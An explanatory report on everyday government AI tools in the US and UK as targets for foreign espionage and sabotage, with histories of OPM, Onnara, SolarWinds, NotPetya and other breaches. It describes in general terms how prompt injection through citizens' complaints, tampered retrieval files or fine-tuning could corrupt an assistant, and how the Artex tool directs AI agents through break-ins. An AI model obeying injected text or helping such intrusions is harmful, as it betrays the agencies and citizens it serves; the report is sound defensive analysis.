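# Everyday government AI as a target for foreign espionage and sabotage

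## What everyday government AI is and what it handles

Administrative AI is the artificial intelligence that governments use for routine office work and for serving the public. Officials use it to draft letters, summarise files, sort claims, transcribe meetings and write code. The term excludes weapons and classified intelligence work. Most of these tools rely on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text that produces new text in reply to a request. Employees usually reach it through a chat window or a button in a word processor. Though these tools look mundane, foreign intelligence services may target them because the letters and claims they handle contain facts about citizens, contracts and policy, and governments have been buying the tools in bulk since 2025.

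### Deployments in the United States

In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for much of the US federal government, started OneGov, a buying programme in which it negotiates as though the whole government were one customer and suppliers cut their prices in return. Some of the first AI tools were almost free. Google's Gemini for Government cost $0.47 per agency when GSA (2025) announced it. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people (Government Executive, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, 2026). GSA later announced a figure of roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Both figures count people with access to the tools, so the number who use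 them is surely lower.

Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported that the near-free deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the end of September 2026. The newer deals charge by use. OpenAI's, due to start on 1 October, halves the price of tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers count to measure a model's work) for 27 months, with no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, described a similar arrangement for Claude at 40 per cent off. Laura Stanton, GSA's acting head of acquisition, said the reason was that agencies increasingly build AI into their regular operations. Charging by use suits that, because software that calls a model all day can run on the same terms as a person typing questions.

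GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, which offers chat, code generation and document summaries in one place. It was free to agencies when it launched in August 2025. By April 2026 it carried models from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic, and 15 agencies used it while others waited for access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). Use was modest, with several thousand employees having tried it by May. Since September agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. Bracken (2026) reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, did not directly address the new charge in an October webinar, but argued that the platform is worth it to agencies because GSA takes over the "boring" work of buying and testing. That is a fair argument, but the arrangement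 also means that 15 agencies rely on one set of checks.

The GSA price list now offers "SI" tools because President Trump has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, but the products are the same. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

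The State Department has gone furthest with a tool of its own. StateChat, an internal chatbot that runs on technology from Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir, opened in 2024 and had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026). After a year-long review, the department cleared it for sensitive but unclassified data, at the level that US rules reserve for systems whose compromise could do severe harm. The government's Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) provided $18.2 million for it. Much of the tool's purpose is drafting diplomatic cables, the formal reports that diplomats send from their posts. Staff wrote an average of 6,300 of them a day in 2023, according to TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The same page reports "98% adoption" but also 62,000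 users in a workforce of 80,000, so the percentage is probably the share of posts using the tool rather than the share of staff.

The State Department would also use StateChat for a less obviously clerical task, picking the foreign service officers who sit on promotion panels, according to a cable reviewed by Reuters (*US State Department cable says agency using AI*, 2025). Other agencies have their own chatbots. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says more than 10,000 of its staff have held over 3 million chats with its in-house bot.

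The public now has a chatbot too. In late September, Washenko (2026) reported in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services. By November, the State Department was planning to let first-time applicants use America.gov to reach a pilot of its online passport application, according to Dille (2026) in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*.

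### Deployments in the United Kingdom

The British government has bought commercial AI assistants and written smaller tools in-house. It ran a trial of generative AI, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, with 20,000 civil servants, who used it to draft documents, summarise long emails, update records and prepare reports. The government said the tools could save each of them nearly two weeks a year (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*), but the participants estimated their own savings (notes to the UK government's press release). Developers in 50 departments tried AI coding assistants from Microsoft and Google, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

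The in-house tools do narrower jobs. Minute transcribes and summarises conversations, and i.AI, the government's AI team, tried it with 400 users in 22 local authorities. Parlex helps officials search parliamentary records, and five government teams joined pilots of it and similar tools in November 2025. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* covers both tools. Consult, which a minister praised in the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers conference*, analyses public replies to official consultations.

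Estimates of how many British officials use these tools depend on the question asked. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported that a quarter of respondents to the 2025 civil service staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. When the think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants, 30 per cent said they used AI at work, and 59 per cent of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not given them, according to *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026). That is roughly one in six of everyone surveyed. Part of Copilot's appeal is that it keeps material inside government systems, but David Black remarked in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. Departments' lists of deployed systems would not include this use.

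In November 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked whether the Foreign Office used any open-weight model from a Chinese developer, meaning one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Uma Kumaran replied, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), that the department does not make such models available to staff "on our cloud platforms". This is narrower than the question because it does not cover models that a supplier might run inside a product the department buys.

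### What the federal inventory counts

The United States has the fullest public list of government AI. Under rules that began with a 2020 executive order, federal agencies report their AI uses each year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from about 2,133 from 41 agencies in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. That is a rise of 69 per cent, although ExecutiveGov calls it more than a doubling. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, also gives 69 per cent, and attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting instructions. Brookings counts only 41 agencies for 2025, so the number of agencies is less certain than the number of uses.

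For administrative AI, the gaps in the list matter more than its total. In 2025 the budget office moved widely used commercial tools into a separate category so that agencies could focus their individual reporting on specialised and riskier applications. As a result, ordinary office assistants no longer get detailed entries. The list also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (the Trump administration's cost-cutting team) brought into agencies, and anything that agencies cannot discuss in public. Agencies report on themselves, and some offices told Brookings they were unsure what to report. Many entries lack a fixed identifier, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a tool has been dropped or renamed.

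Just over 1,600 of the inventory's entries give details of who built the tool. Among these, Brookings found that contractors helped build 72 per cent of the tools in full operation, while agencies built the other 28 per cent alone. This bears directly on foreign access, because outside companies usually work on an agency's AI at some point.

### What staff put into the tools

Records of real conversations are scarce, but reporters and researchers have obtained some through public-records requests. *GovChat* is a collection of 3,216 chatbot threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five US states, dating from 2023 to 2026. Besides ordinary email drafting, the threads covered policy analysis (651 threads), contracting (508) and public outreach (319). Two public broadcasters obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials in Washington state, according to OPB's *Washington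 city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The officials had asked ChatGPT for mayoral letters, talking points, grant applications, replies to audit recommendations and answers to constituents' emails.

None of this material is classified, but much of it is worth reading early. A company bidding for a contract would like to see how officials weigh the bids, and a foreign ministry would like to see another country's policy analysis while the policy is still undecided. The Interior Department (2026) gives similar examples of sensitive data in its rules for staff: personally identifiable information, pre-decisional information, procurement-sensitive material and controlled unclassified information. Staff may enter such data only into tools that run inside an approved "trust boundary", a set of systems the department has vetted. They must judge a document's sensitivity themselves,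 from its markings or by asking for guidance.

The logs that researchers can see come from states and cities. Federal conversations may well look different, and StateChat's almost certainly do.

### One request, from prompt to action

A caseworker might ask an agency's AI assistant to draft a reply to a citizen who has complained about a late payment. The request she types and the complaint she pastes in make up the prompt. The software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the tool's operator, such as to use plain language or refuse certain topics. She normally never sees these instructions.

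The next step is retrieval, in which the tool looks up documents and passes the relevant passages to the model along with her request. GOV.UK Chat, a British pilot, answers questions by drawing on the more than 700,000 pages of the government's website, according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025). StateChat similarly searches the department's rule manuals in the background. Retrieval lets an agency keep answers current by changing a file, without retraining the model. It also makes the quality of each answer depend on the quality of the files and on whoever can edit them.

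The model receives the caseworker's request, the standing instructions, the complaint and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text in a document, email or web page that an AI tool wrongly treats as an instruction. The person who wrote the text needs no account on the agency's system, because the tool only has to read what they sent. A complaints inbox is exposed because its purpose is to accept text from strangers.

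The model usually runs in a supplier's data centre. It may be the general model that the supplier sells to everyone, or the agency may have had it fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as past replies that senior staff thought good. A bad document in the files used for retrieval affects only what the model reads, so deleting it improves the next answer. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, any fault it introduces remains until somebody notices and retrains the model.

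The caseworker edits the AI's draft and sends it, and the system keeps a record. GSA's platform gathers detailed data on how people use the models, partly to spot unusual behaviour, according to Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*. In some places the law requires more. North Carolina's public-records act covers both an official's prompts and the tool's answers, according to UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Logs help investigators work out what happened after an incident. They also form an archive of what officials were thinking about, which did not exist when the caseworker wrote her own letters.

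For many tools the process stops there. But GSA already describes assistants that chain tasks together for contracting officers by gathering the relevant regulations, checking inputs and making recommendations. Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, said the department wants "AI agents that will take actions for humans" (Government Executive, *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*, 2025). For example, she wanted the chatbot to tell her how much leave she had and then file the leave slip, "which is in a different system" (Briefly, *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*). To do that, the tool needs permission to write to the second system. A mistaken answer can then take effect without a person checking it first.

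Control over these steps divides roughly as follows.

| Part | The agency controls | The supplier controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who has an account; what data staff may enter | The design of the chat software, if the agency bought it ready-made |
| Retrieval | Which files the tool may search | The search software, if it comes with the product |
| Model | Which model to use; the examples for any fine-tuning | The original training data, the model's parameters, updates |
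| Answer | Whether a person checks it before use | Built-in filters and refusals |
| Log | Who may read the agency's copy, and for how long it keeps it | Any copy on the supplier's machines, within the contract |
| Action | Which systems the tool may enter; which steps need approval | How dependably the model keeps to those limits |

Real arrangements divide the work less neatly than the table does. On USAi, GSA sits between the two parties, and its own team built in the access roles, system prompts and guardrails, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. An agency that uses the platform therefore hands some of the work in the table's second column to another part of government.

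A 2026 change to StateChat illustrates the "model" row. After the president directed agencies to cancel their Anthropic contracts, the department replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's built-in knowledge then ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The department could switch to another supplier's model but could not choose what that model had learned. Staff kept the same chat window, and this time the department told them that the model had changed.

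### Espionage, sabotage and what they damage

Security specialists classify the harm an attacker can do by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read a system's data. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the data, the software or the model. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

Espionage is an attack on confidentiality. A foreign intelligence service obtains the claims files, the draft contract or the cable by exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a system. Sabotage deliberately damages or disrupts the work a government system does by attacking its integrity or availability. In the caseworker's office, a spy would copy the complaints, while a saboteur might take the assistant offline in the week payments are due or corrupt it so that it gives claimants the wrong deadline.

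An outage is obvious, but theft and quiet corruption work best when nobody notices. Corruption is easier to hide in an AI tool because the tool already makes mistakes. In the *GovChat* threads, 19 per cent of the legal citations that chatbots produced were wrong with no attacker involved, so a wrong deadline that an attacker put in a letter would look like another ordinary error.

Spying and sabotage differ more in purpose than in method. An intruder who can read the files that an AI tool searches may also be able to change them, and officials who discover the intrusion cannot tell its purpose from the access alone. Shifting what a model says is even harder to classify. If someone makes a briefing tool lean slightly towards a foreign government's version of a dispute, the tool keeps working and no information leaks, but this still counts as a breach of integrity because someone has secretly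 altered what the tool does.

### Why unimportant tools might be good targets

Few of these tools would appear on a list of national assets. A transcription service for council meetings, for example, could fail for a day and few people outside the council would care. But tools that seem unimportant individually may together be valuable targets, because they are numerous, connected and lightly guarded.

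Everyday government AI systems are numerous. *GovChat*, which covers only the United States, catalogues chatbot deployments at 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments. These systems are also becoming more connected, partly on official advice. The State Department's playbook for other agencies recommends one shared platform for many AI products, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). The Energy Department has put its chatbot inside such a platform.

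Only some everyday government AI is lightly guarded. StateChat went through a year of security review, and an agency that moves staff off personal phones and onto a vetted platform has probably made itself safer. But only 12.3 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory carry the "high-impact" label that brings extra safeguards, and the unofficial tools that British civil servants described to Re:State have no government protection at all. Foreign services also already steal government data through stolen passwords and hacked suppliers, and a spy who can read the whole mail server has little need of the assistant that summarises it. The AI tool adds to the danger only where it gives an intruder something those older routes do not, such as easier entry, a wider view across many offices, or a way to change what officials read without touching the files themselves.

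## How foreign states have attacked ordinary administrative systems

Foreign states have been breaking into governments' administrative systems for more than a decade, and they have rarely needed sophisticated methods. The best-documented break-in was at a personnel office.

### The theft of American personnel files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources department, and in the 2010s it also handled background investigations for most people who needed a security clearance. In 2015 it disclosed two related thefts. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, intruders took the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former employees, and background-investigation records containing the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of those 21.5 million were not applicants themselves, and most of these were applicants'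 spouses or partners. Allowing for overlap, the two thefts affected about 22.1 million people. That September, OPM (2015) raised its count of stolen records that included fingerprints to about 5.6 million, after officials found archived records they had not yet analysed.

In the background files, applicants had described drug use, gambling debts and visits to doctors about their mental health, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2016) in its summary of a 241-page report by investigators for the House of Representatives.

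According to the investigators' timeline, the US government's computer emergency team warned the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in March 2014 that data was leaving its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder for a while to learn more. On 7 May, a second intruder logged in with credentials issued to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, and installed malware without being noticed. On 27 May, OPM expelled the first intruder in an operation called the "Big Bang" and thought the problem was over. The second intruder copied the background files in July and August, the personnel records in December, and the fingerprints from late March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April 2015, eleven months after the KeyPoint login.

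*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), by the House Oversight Committee, concludes that the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management was preventable. It judges that a second check at login, which federal rules had long required, would have shut the intruder out.

Most observers blame China, and the public evidence for that is decent but indirect. The House investigators thought a group known as Axiom had probably carried out the intrusion found in 2014, and another called Deep Panda was probably behind those found in 2015. They relied on the malware and on similarities to hacks that others had already tied to those groups, Federal News Network reported. Investigators usually identify a pattern of methods this way, and someone else then has to connect that pattern to a government.

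Stolen human resources files can expose people who are missing from them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an American diplomat in Beijing who did not appear in OPM's files might well be an intelligence officer. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy after the breach. The withdrawal was a precaution, and the Post's account did not show that Chinese officials had identified any officers this way.

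Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said in remarks quoted by Security Affairs that during the Cold War "nobody would have thought of OPM as a target", referring to the Office of Personnel Management. He attributed this to its use of paper files, since a spy cannot easily carry off millions of folders. Moving the files onto a network made the office a valuable target, even though its work stayed the same. Chat logs from office AI tools may be becoming valuable targets too.

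Krebs also reported that a source in the intelligence community had asked him whether intruders who went unnoticed for so long could have altered records, for instance by granting a clearance to somebody they had recruited. Krebs had heard no good answer. There is no evidence that this happened, but OPM could see so little of the traffic on its own systems that the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

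### Three years inside South Korea's document system

Hackers read South Korean government documents in Onnara, the system that officials in ministries and local governments use to draft, approve and file them. In October 2025 the National Intelligence Service and the Interior Ministry confirmed that hackers had been getting into the system from September 2022 until July 2025. The hackers logged in through the remote-access service that staff use away from the office, with real officials' digital certificates and passwords, so they looked like staff working remotely.

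The authorities did not say how many documents the hackers had read, and at the time of the announcement the intelligence service was still trying to establish which ones. The damage is hard to judge because the hackers had access to draft policy for nearly three years, which could be disastrous, but they may have read mostly minutes and leave requests.

Nobody has settled who did it either. The public first heard of the intrusion in August 2025, when the hacker magazine Phrack published material that two anonymous hackers said they had taken from the intruder's computer. They identified the owner as a member of Kimsuky, a North Korean group. South Korea's intelligence service declined to name a culprit, noting that the operator had translated Korean text into Chinese and had also tried to attack targets in Taiwan. South Korea responded by adding a second check at login, as the United States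 had done after the OPM breach.

### Shutting down Albania's services and Ukraine's registers

Both of those operations depended on nobody noticing. In Albania and Ukraine the attackers wanted everybody to notice.

On 15 July 2022 attackers began encrypting and wiping Albanian government computers, and the government shut down its online services to contain the damage. The timing was bad because Albania had moved most public services onto a single portal, e-Albania, that spring, and had closed many of the counters that issued certificates. Services came back over the following days. Prime Minister Edi Rama later said that the systems were fully working again and that the attackers had not irreversibly wiped any data. Microsoft, which helped to investigate, estimated that the attempted destruction had affected less than a tenth of the government's computer environment.

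A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed the attack and posed as angry Albanians. It objected to Albania sheltering the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that had planned a conference there that month. In September Albania blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied involvement.

The evidence against Iran is the strongest in any of these cases. Microsoft's investigators said the attackers had operated from Iran, that an Iranian group had used the wiping code before, and that the ransomware carried the same digital certificate as other Iranian tools. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that the intruders had entered about 14 months before the attack, through an old flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software SharePoint, and had spent part of that time copying officials' email. Iran was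 therefore able to switch from espionage to sabotage using access it already had.

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack took down the registers run by Ukraine's Justice Ministry, which record births, marriages, deaths, property ownership and companies. Without them, notaries could not complete house sales, and many of the services in the government's phone app stopped working. The ministry restored the registers in stages over about a month.

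Olha Stefanishyna, then deputy prime minister and justice minister, blamed Russia, and Ukraine's security service said it suspected hackers working for Russian military intelligence. A pro-Russian group, XakNet, claimed on Telegram that it had got in through a contractor and deleted the databases and their backups. The ministry said it had not lost the data, and the recovery supports this. Ukraine released much less technical evidence than Microsoft did for Albania, so the attribution rests mainly on XakNet's claim, the war, and Russia's record in Ukraine, which includes the NotPetya malware of 2017.

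### The American intrusions of late 2026

Over about a week in November 2026, three American agencies had trouble with systems that few outsiders had heard of.

The Agriculture Department office that runs farm programmes told staff on 16 November of a breach involving its mapping, payment and contracting systems, and shut them down until further notice, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The systems were still disrupted on 20 November, when farmers were trying to sell grain, make loan payments and close their books for the year. Richard Fordyce, the undersecretary in charge, called it a "cyberthreat" and expected most systems back within days. It was not yet clear who had broken in or whether they had taken anything, according to *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). As in Albania, the defenders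 switched the systems off. A state may be able to stop an office's work without damaging its systems, by convincing staff that there is a serious threat.

The FBI was next, on 19 November, with a reported breach involving the National Crime Information Center, the database through which local, state and federal police share warrants and records of fugitives and missing people. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, reported that the FBI had not responded to requests for comment, although President Trump said he had been briefed. Anybody who has been arrested or reported missing could be affected, according to Sabin (2026), in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*. Two months earlier, criminals had broken into the FBI's jobs website and allegedly stolen information about every employee, so criminals as well as foreign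 governments seek this kind of data.

On 24 November, news came out that hackers had breached an unclassified system that analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to study public material such as news, satellite images and paid data feeds. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said that the exposure was limited and that the hackers had not reached classified networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the disruption was soon over.

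Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that although the raw material is public, an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns what American intelligence is interested in and where its blind spots are. An official's questions to a chatbot would reveal the same things.

On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials were now "more confident" that hackers tied to China had carried out all three intrusions (the fullest retelling is IANS, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*, 2026). Officials said the hackers had used Artex, a program that uses outside AI models and directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for cyber defence, and hackers adapted it. According to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026), it typically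 tries exploits for known flaws that the target may not have patched.

The public evidence against China is still thin and comes from unnamed officials and outside experts. No agency had confirmed a culprit by the evening of the Times report. The use of Artex is not enough to identify the attacker, because Microsoft has seen both state-backed and criminal groups use it. CISA published an alert on 30 November about "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies and state and local governments, but did not attribute them to any country. It is also unclear how serious the three breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing that officials have seen before.

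Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the New York Times that Beijing opposes "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". Western officials and security companies regularly accuse Chinese hackers of large spying campaigns, and Beijing regularly rejects the charge, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

These reports therefore describe AI as the attackers' tool. None claims that an agency's chatbot, assistant or model was a target or a way in. This is weak evidence that no such system was attacked or used, because agencies seldom publish a list of what an intruder accessed. But the reporting does not support citing the November breaches as attacks on government AI.

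### Would a state bother with an office AI tool?

The sceptical argument has some support from Banerjee and Aarne (2026), who argue in *AI Integrity* that the US government should do much more to protect models from tampering. They concede that foreign states are unlikely, at current levels of AI capability, to spend heavily on degrading American models. They point out that state sabotage has historically targeted military technology or critical infrastructure, as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. A hacking service also has limited staff and few zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker and therefore unpatched), and may not want to use one on a minor target. An attacker who is caught also risks diplomatic damage and retaliation.

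The sceptic can add that a spy with a stolen password has little need of the AI tool.

The historical point is the weakest, because states very probably attacked Albania's portal and Ukraine's registers, which were neither weapons nor power stations. A sceptic can reply that these systems were not ordinary, because when a country has closed its in-person service counters or keeps its only record of who owns which house in one database, that system is infrastructure whatever its official label. I think this is right, but it does not help the sceptic much, because an AI assistant can also become infrastructure once enough offices can't work without it. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI systems to become more like critical infrastructure. They also suggest that North Korea would have a strong incentive to tamper with American AI agents if it learned that agencies were using them to speed up bureaucratic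 work. That example is hypothetical, but the agencies' plans for such agents are public.

The scarcity of zero-days did not protect these systems, because the attackers had other ways in. The intruder at OPM used a contractor's login, the hackers in Onnara used officials' certificates, and the attackers in Albania used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2019. Artex is designed to get in through known flaws. It also lets attackers work with fewer people, since AI agents do steps that once needed a person. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that one China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. When attackers can add another target with almost no extra effort, being unimportant no longer protects an office much.

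Fear of being identified seems to restrain spies very little. South Korea never settled on a culprit for Onnara. Shortly before a summit with Xi Jinping in November, Trump said of Chinese hacking, "We spy on China; they spy on us". Sabotage is riskier. Iran's attack on Albania led to a break in diplomatic relations and American sanctions. Yet within days of the break, Albania reported another attack, on its border police's computers, and blamed the same attackers. Both known acts of sabotage took place between governments that were already enemies, and in one case they were at war. A state on tolerable terms with its target has more to lose, which is probably why the quieter cases are all thefts.

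The objection that holds up best is that ordinary intrusion is enough. The published evidence doesn't show an attack on an AI system in any of these cases, and in most of them the attackers got in through a valid login or an old flaw. A foreign service that wants to steal files has little reason to change its methods. Thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 did hijack one of its AI tools, but that was one step among many.

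The objection applies less to what an intruder does after getting in. Someone who logs in as an official can use whatever that official can use, including an assistant that searches thousands of files. The hackers who broke into South Korea's Onnara system had to search it themselves for almost three years. An assistant would have saved them time, but it might also have logged every question they asked.

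The record gives the least guidance on quiet corruption, because no public case here shows a foreign state secretly altering administrative records and leaving them in use. The closest the OPM affair comes is a question about forged clearances that Krebs passed on. States may not have tried it, or nobody may have caught them. Tools like Artex do not obviously make it easier. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said in remarks Constantin quoted that the speed comes with less stealth and depth, and a slow, invisible change to what officials read needs both. The service best placed to attempt it would resemble the patient intruder at OPM more than the fast ones of November 2026.

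The OPM intruder got in through a contractor. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House committee, refused to support its report on OPM partly because the report ignored the role of contractors. He thought the most significant deficiency the investigation found was that federal cybersecurity depended on contractors whose security requirements were inadequate.

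## How software suppliers have been used to reach governments

An intruder who compromises a software company can get into thousands of organisations at once, because its customers install whatever it sends them. By comparison, the contractor's login used against the Office of Personnel Management let an intruder into a single agency. An attack that reaches its target through a trusted supplier, component or update is called a supply-chain compromise. Of the four cases that investigators have documented well, only one was clearly an operation against government agencies, though agencies use the same kinds of software as the victims of the other three.

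### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that IT staff use to monitor and manage the devices on a network. Orion needs access to many systems to do this, so administrators often gave it broad privileges, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020).

Intruders entered SolarWinds' network around January 2019. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published by SolarWinds, explains that the company never established how they got in. They spent at least nine months there with stolen credentials, studying the company's software development systems. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into its Orion software. They then put the real implant into versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020.

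The intruders altered Orion during the build, the automated process that turns source code, the text programmers write and read, into the file that customers run. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a SolarWinds engineer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then added a digital signature to the finished file, a code that a publisher computes from the file with a secret key. A customer's computer can use the signature to check that the file came from the publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The altered file passed this check because SolarWinds itself had signed and published it.

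Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the altered versions of its software. The implant contacted an outside server, and the intruders then chose which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimates that they hacked fewer than 100 customers this way. Some customers had never installed the download, others ran it on servers with no internet access, and the intruders ignored most of the rest. The White House gave a higher count of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. Its count may be higher partly because it includes victims the same intruders reached by other means, since CISA found that they also guessed passwords and abused badly secured accounts. Either count is less than one per cent of the organisations that may have downloaded the implant.

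*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), given to Congress, describes how the security company discovered the intrusion. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. The employee had not registered one. More than 100 people worked on the investigation, and when they had exhausted almost every other lead they took apart the company's copy of Orion and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years. Mandia said that the other victims did not know they had been breached until the police or a business partner told them.

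The US government attributed the SolarWinds operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products. The harm is hard to measure because stealing information causes no visible damage. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that agencies' uneven records limited the evidence investigators could collect. Investigators will probably never identify everything the SVR read.

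CISA also advised agencies that went back to Orion to install later updates within 48 hours of release. This was sound advice even after a poisoned update, because an agency that stops trusting updates leaves many more known flaws unpatched. The attackers who shut down Albania's services, for example, got in through a flaw that Microsoft had patched years earlier.

### NotPetya and Ukraine's tax software

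Ukrainian organisations use the accounting program M.E.Doc to send tax information to their government. In 2017 Russian military intelligence officers used it to spread code that wrecked computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The charges against the six are accusations, but the British and American governments had already blamed the Russian military for the attack in statements made in February 2018.

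The security company ESET found the implant in three M.E.Doc updates, the first from 14 April 2017. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) concludes that the attackers had probably obtained the program's source code. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official identification number. The implant collected these numbers from the accounts on each machine, so the attackers could tell exactly whose computer they had reached. It sent the numbers to the supplier's usual address inside M.E.Doc's routine checks for updates. It could also copy files and run commands, which made it useful for both spying and sabotage.

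On 27 June the attackers turned to sabotage, redirecting update requests for a little over three hours to a server in France that delivered the destructive program now known as NotPetya. It encrypted files and demanded $300, but the ransom demand was a ruse, because the attackers could not decrypt the files of anyone who paid. The program then spread across connected networks on its own. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, it reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, about two hours after the first deliveries, through a link to another infected organisation's network. The group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and some administrative systems for almost a month.

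NotPetya reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the malware hit government computers in several countries. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery at one subsidiary, and an American drug maker spent more than $500 million. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* put the total damage in the billions of dollars.

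The implant had been in place for ten weeks by then, and it was discovered only because the attackers launched an attack too conspicuous to miss. They had launched a smaller ransomware attack on 18 May, three days after the second tampered update, but it infected few machines. ESET suspects this was because M.E.Doc's developers had happened to release a clean update on 17 May, which most users had already installed.

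### Tax software that companies in China had to install

In the SolarWinds and M.E.Doc cases, the attackers exploited customers' trust in a supplier. Much about the Chinese case is still unclear, including the suppliers' role.

In April 2020 the security company Trustwave searched the network of a technology firm that sold to the American, Australian and British governments and had recently opened offices in China. The firm's local bank had required it to install a program called Intelligent Tax, made by the Chinese company Aisino. The program handled taxes properly, but two hours after installation it secretly downloaded a second program, which gave an unknown party full control of the computer through a backdoor. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* reports that this second program, named GoldenSpy by the researchers, stayed on the machine even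 after a user removed the tax software. GoldenSpy carried the valid digital signature of another Chinese company, Chenkuo, and was labeled a certified upgrade service.

Three days after Trustwave published on 25 June, Intelligent Tax began delivering a tool that deleted GoldenSpy, erased its traces and then deleted itself, all without telling the user. Trustwave noted in *GoldenSpy* that the tool followed the company's own removal instructions step by step. The tool removed a threat to customers, but it also showed that whoever ran the channel could still install any program on their machines.

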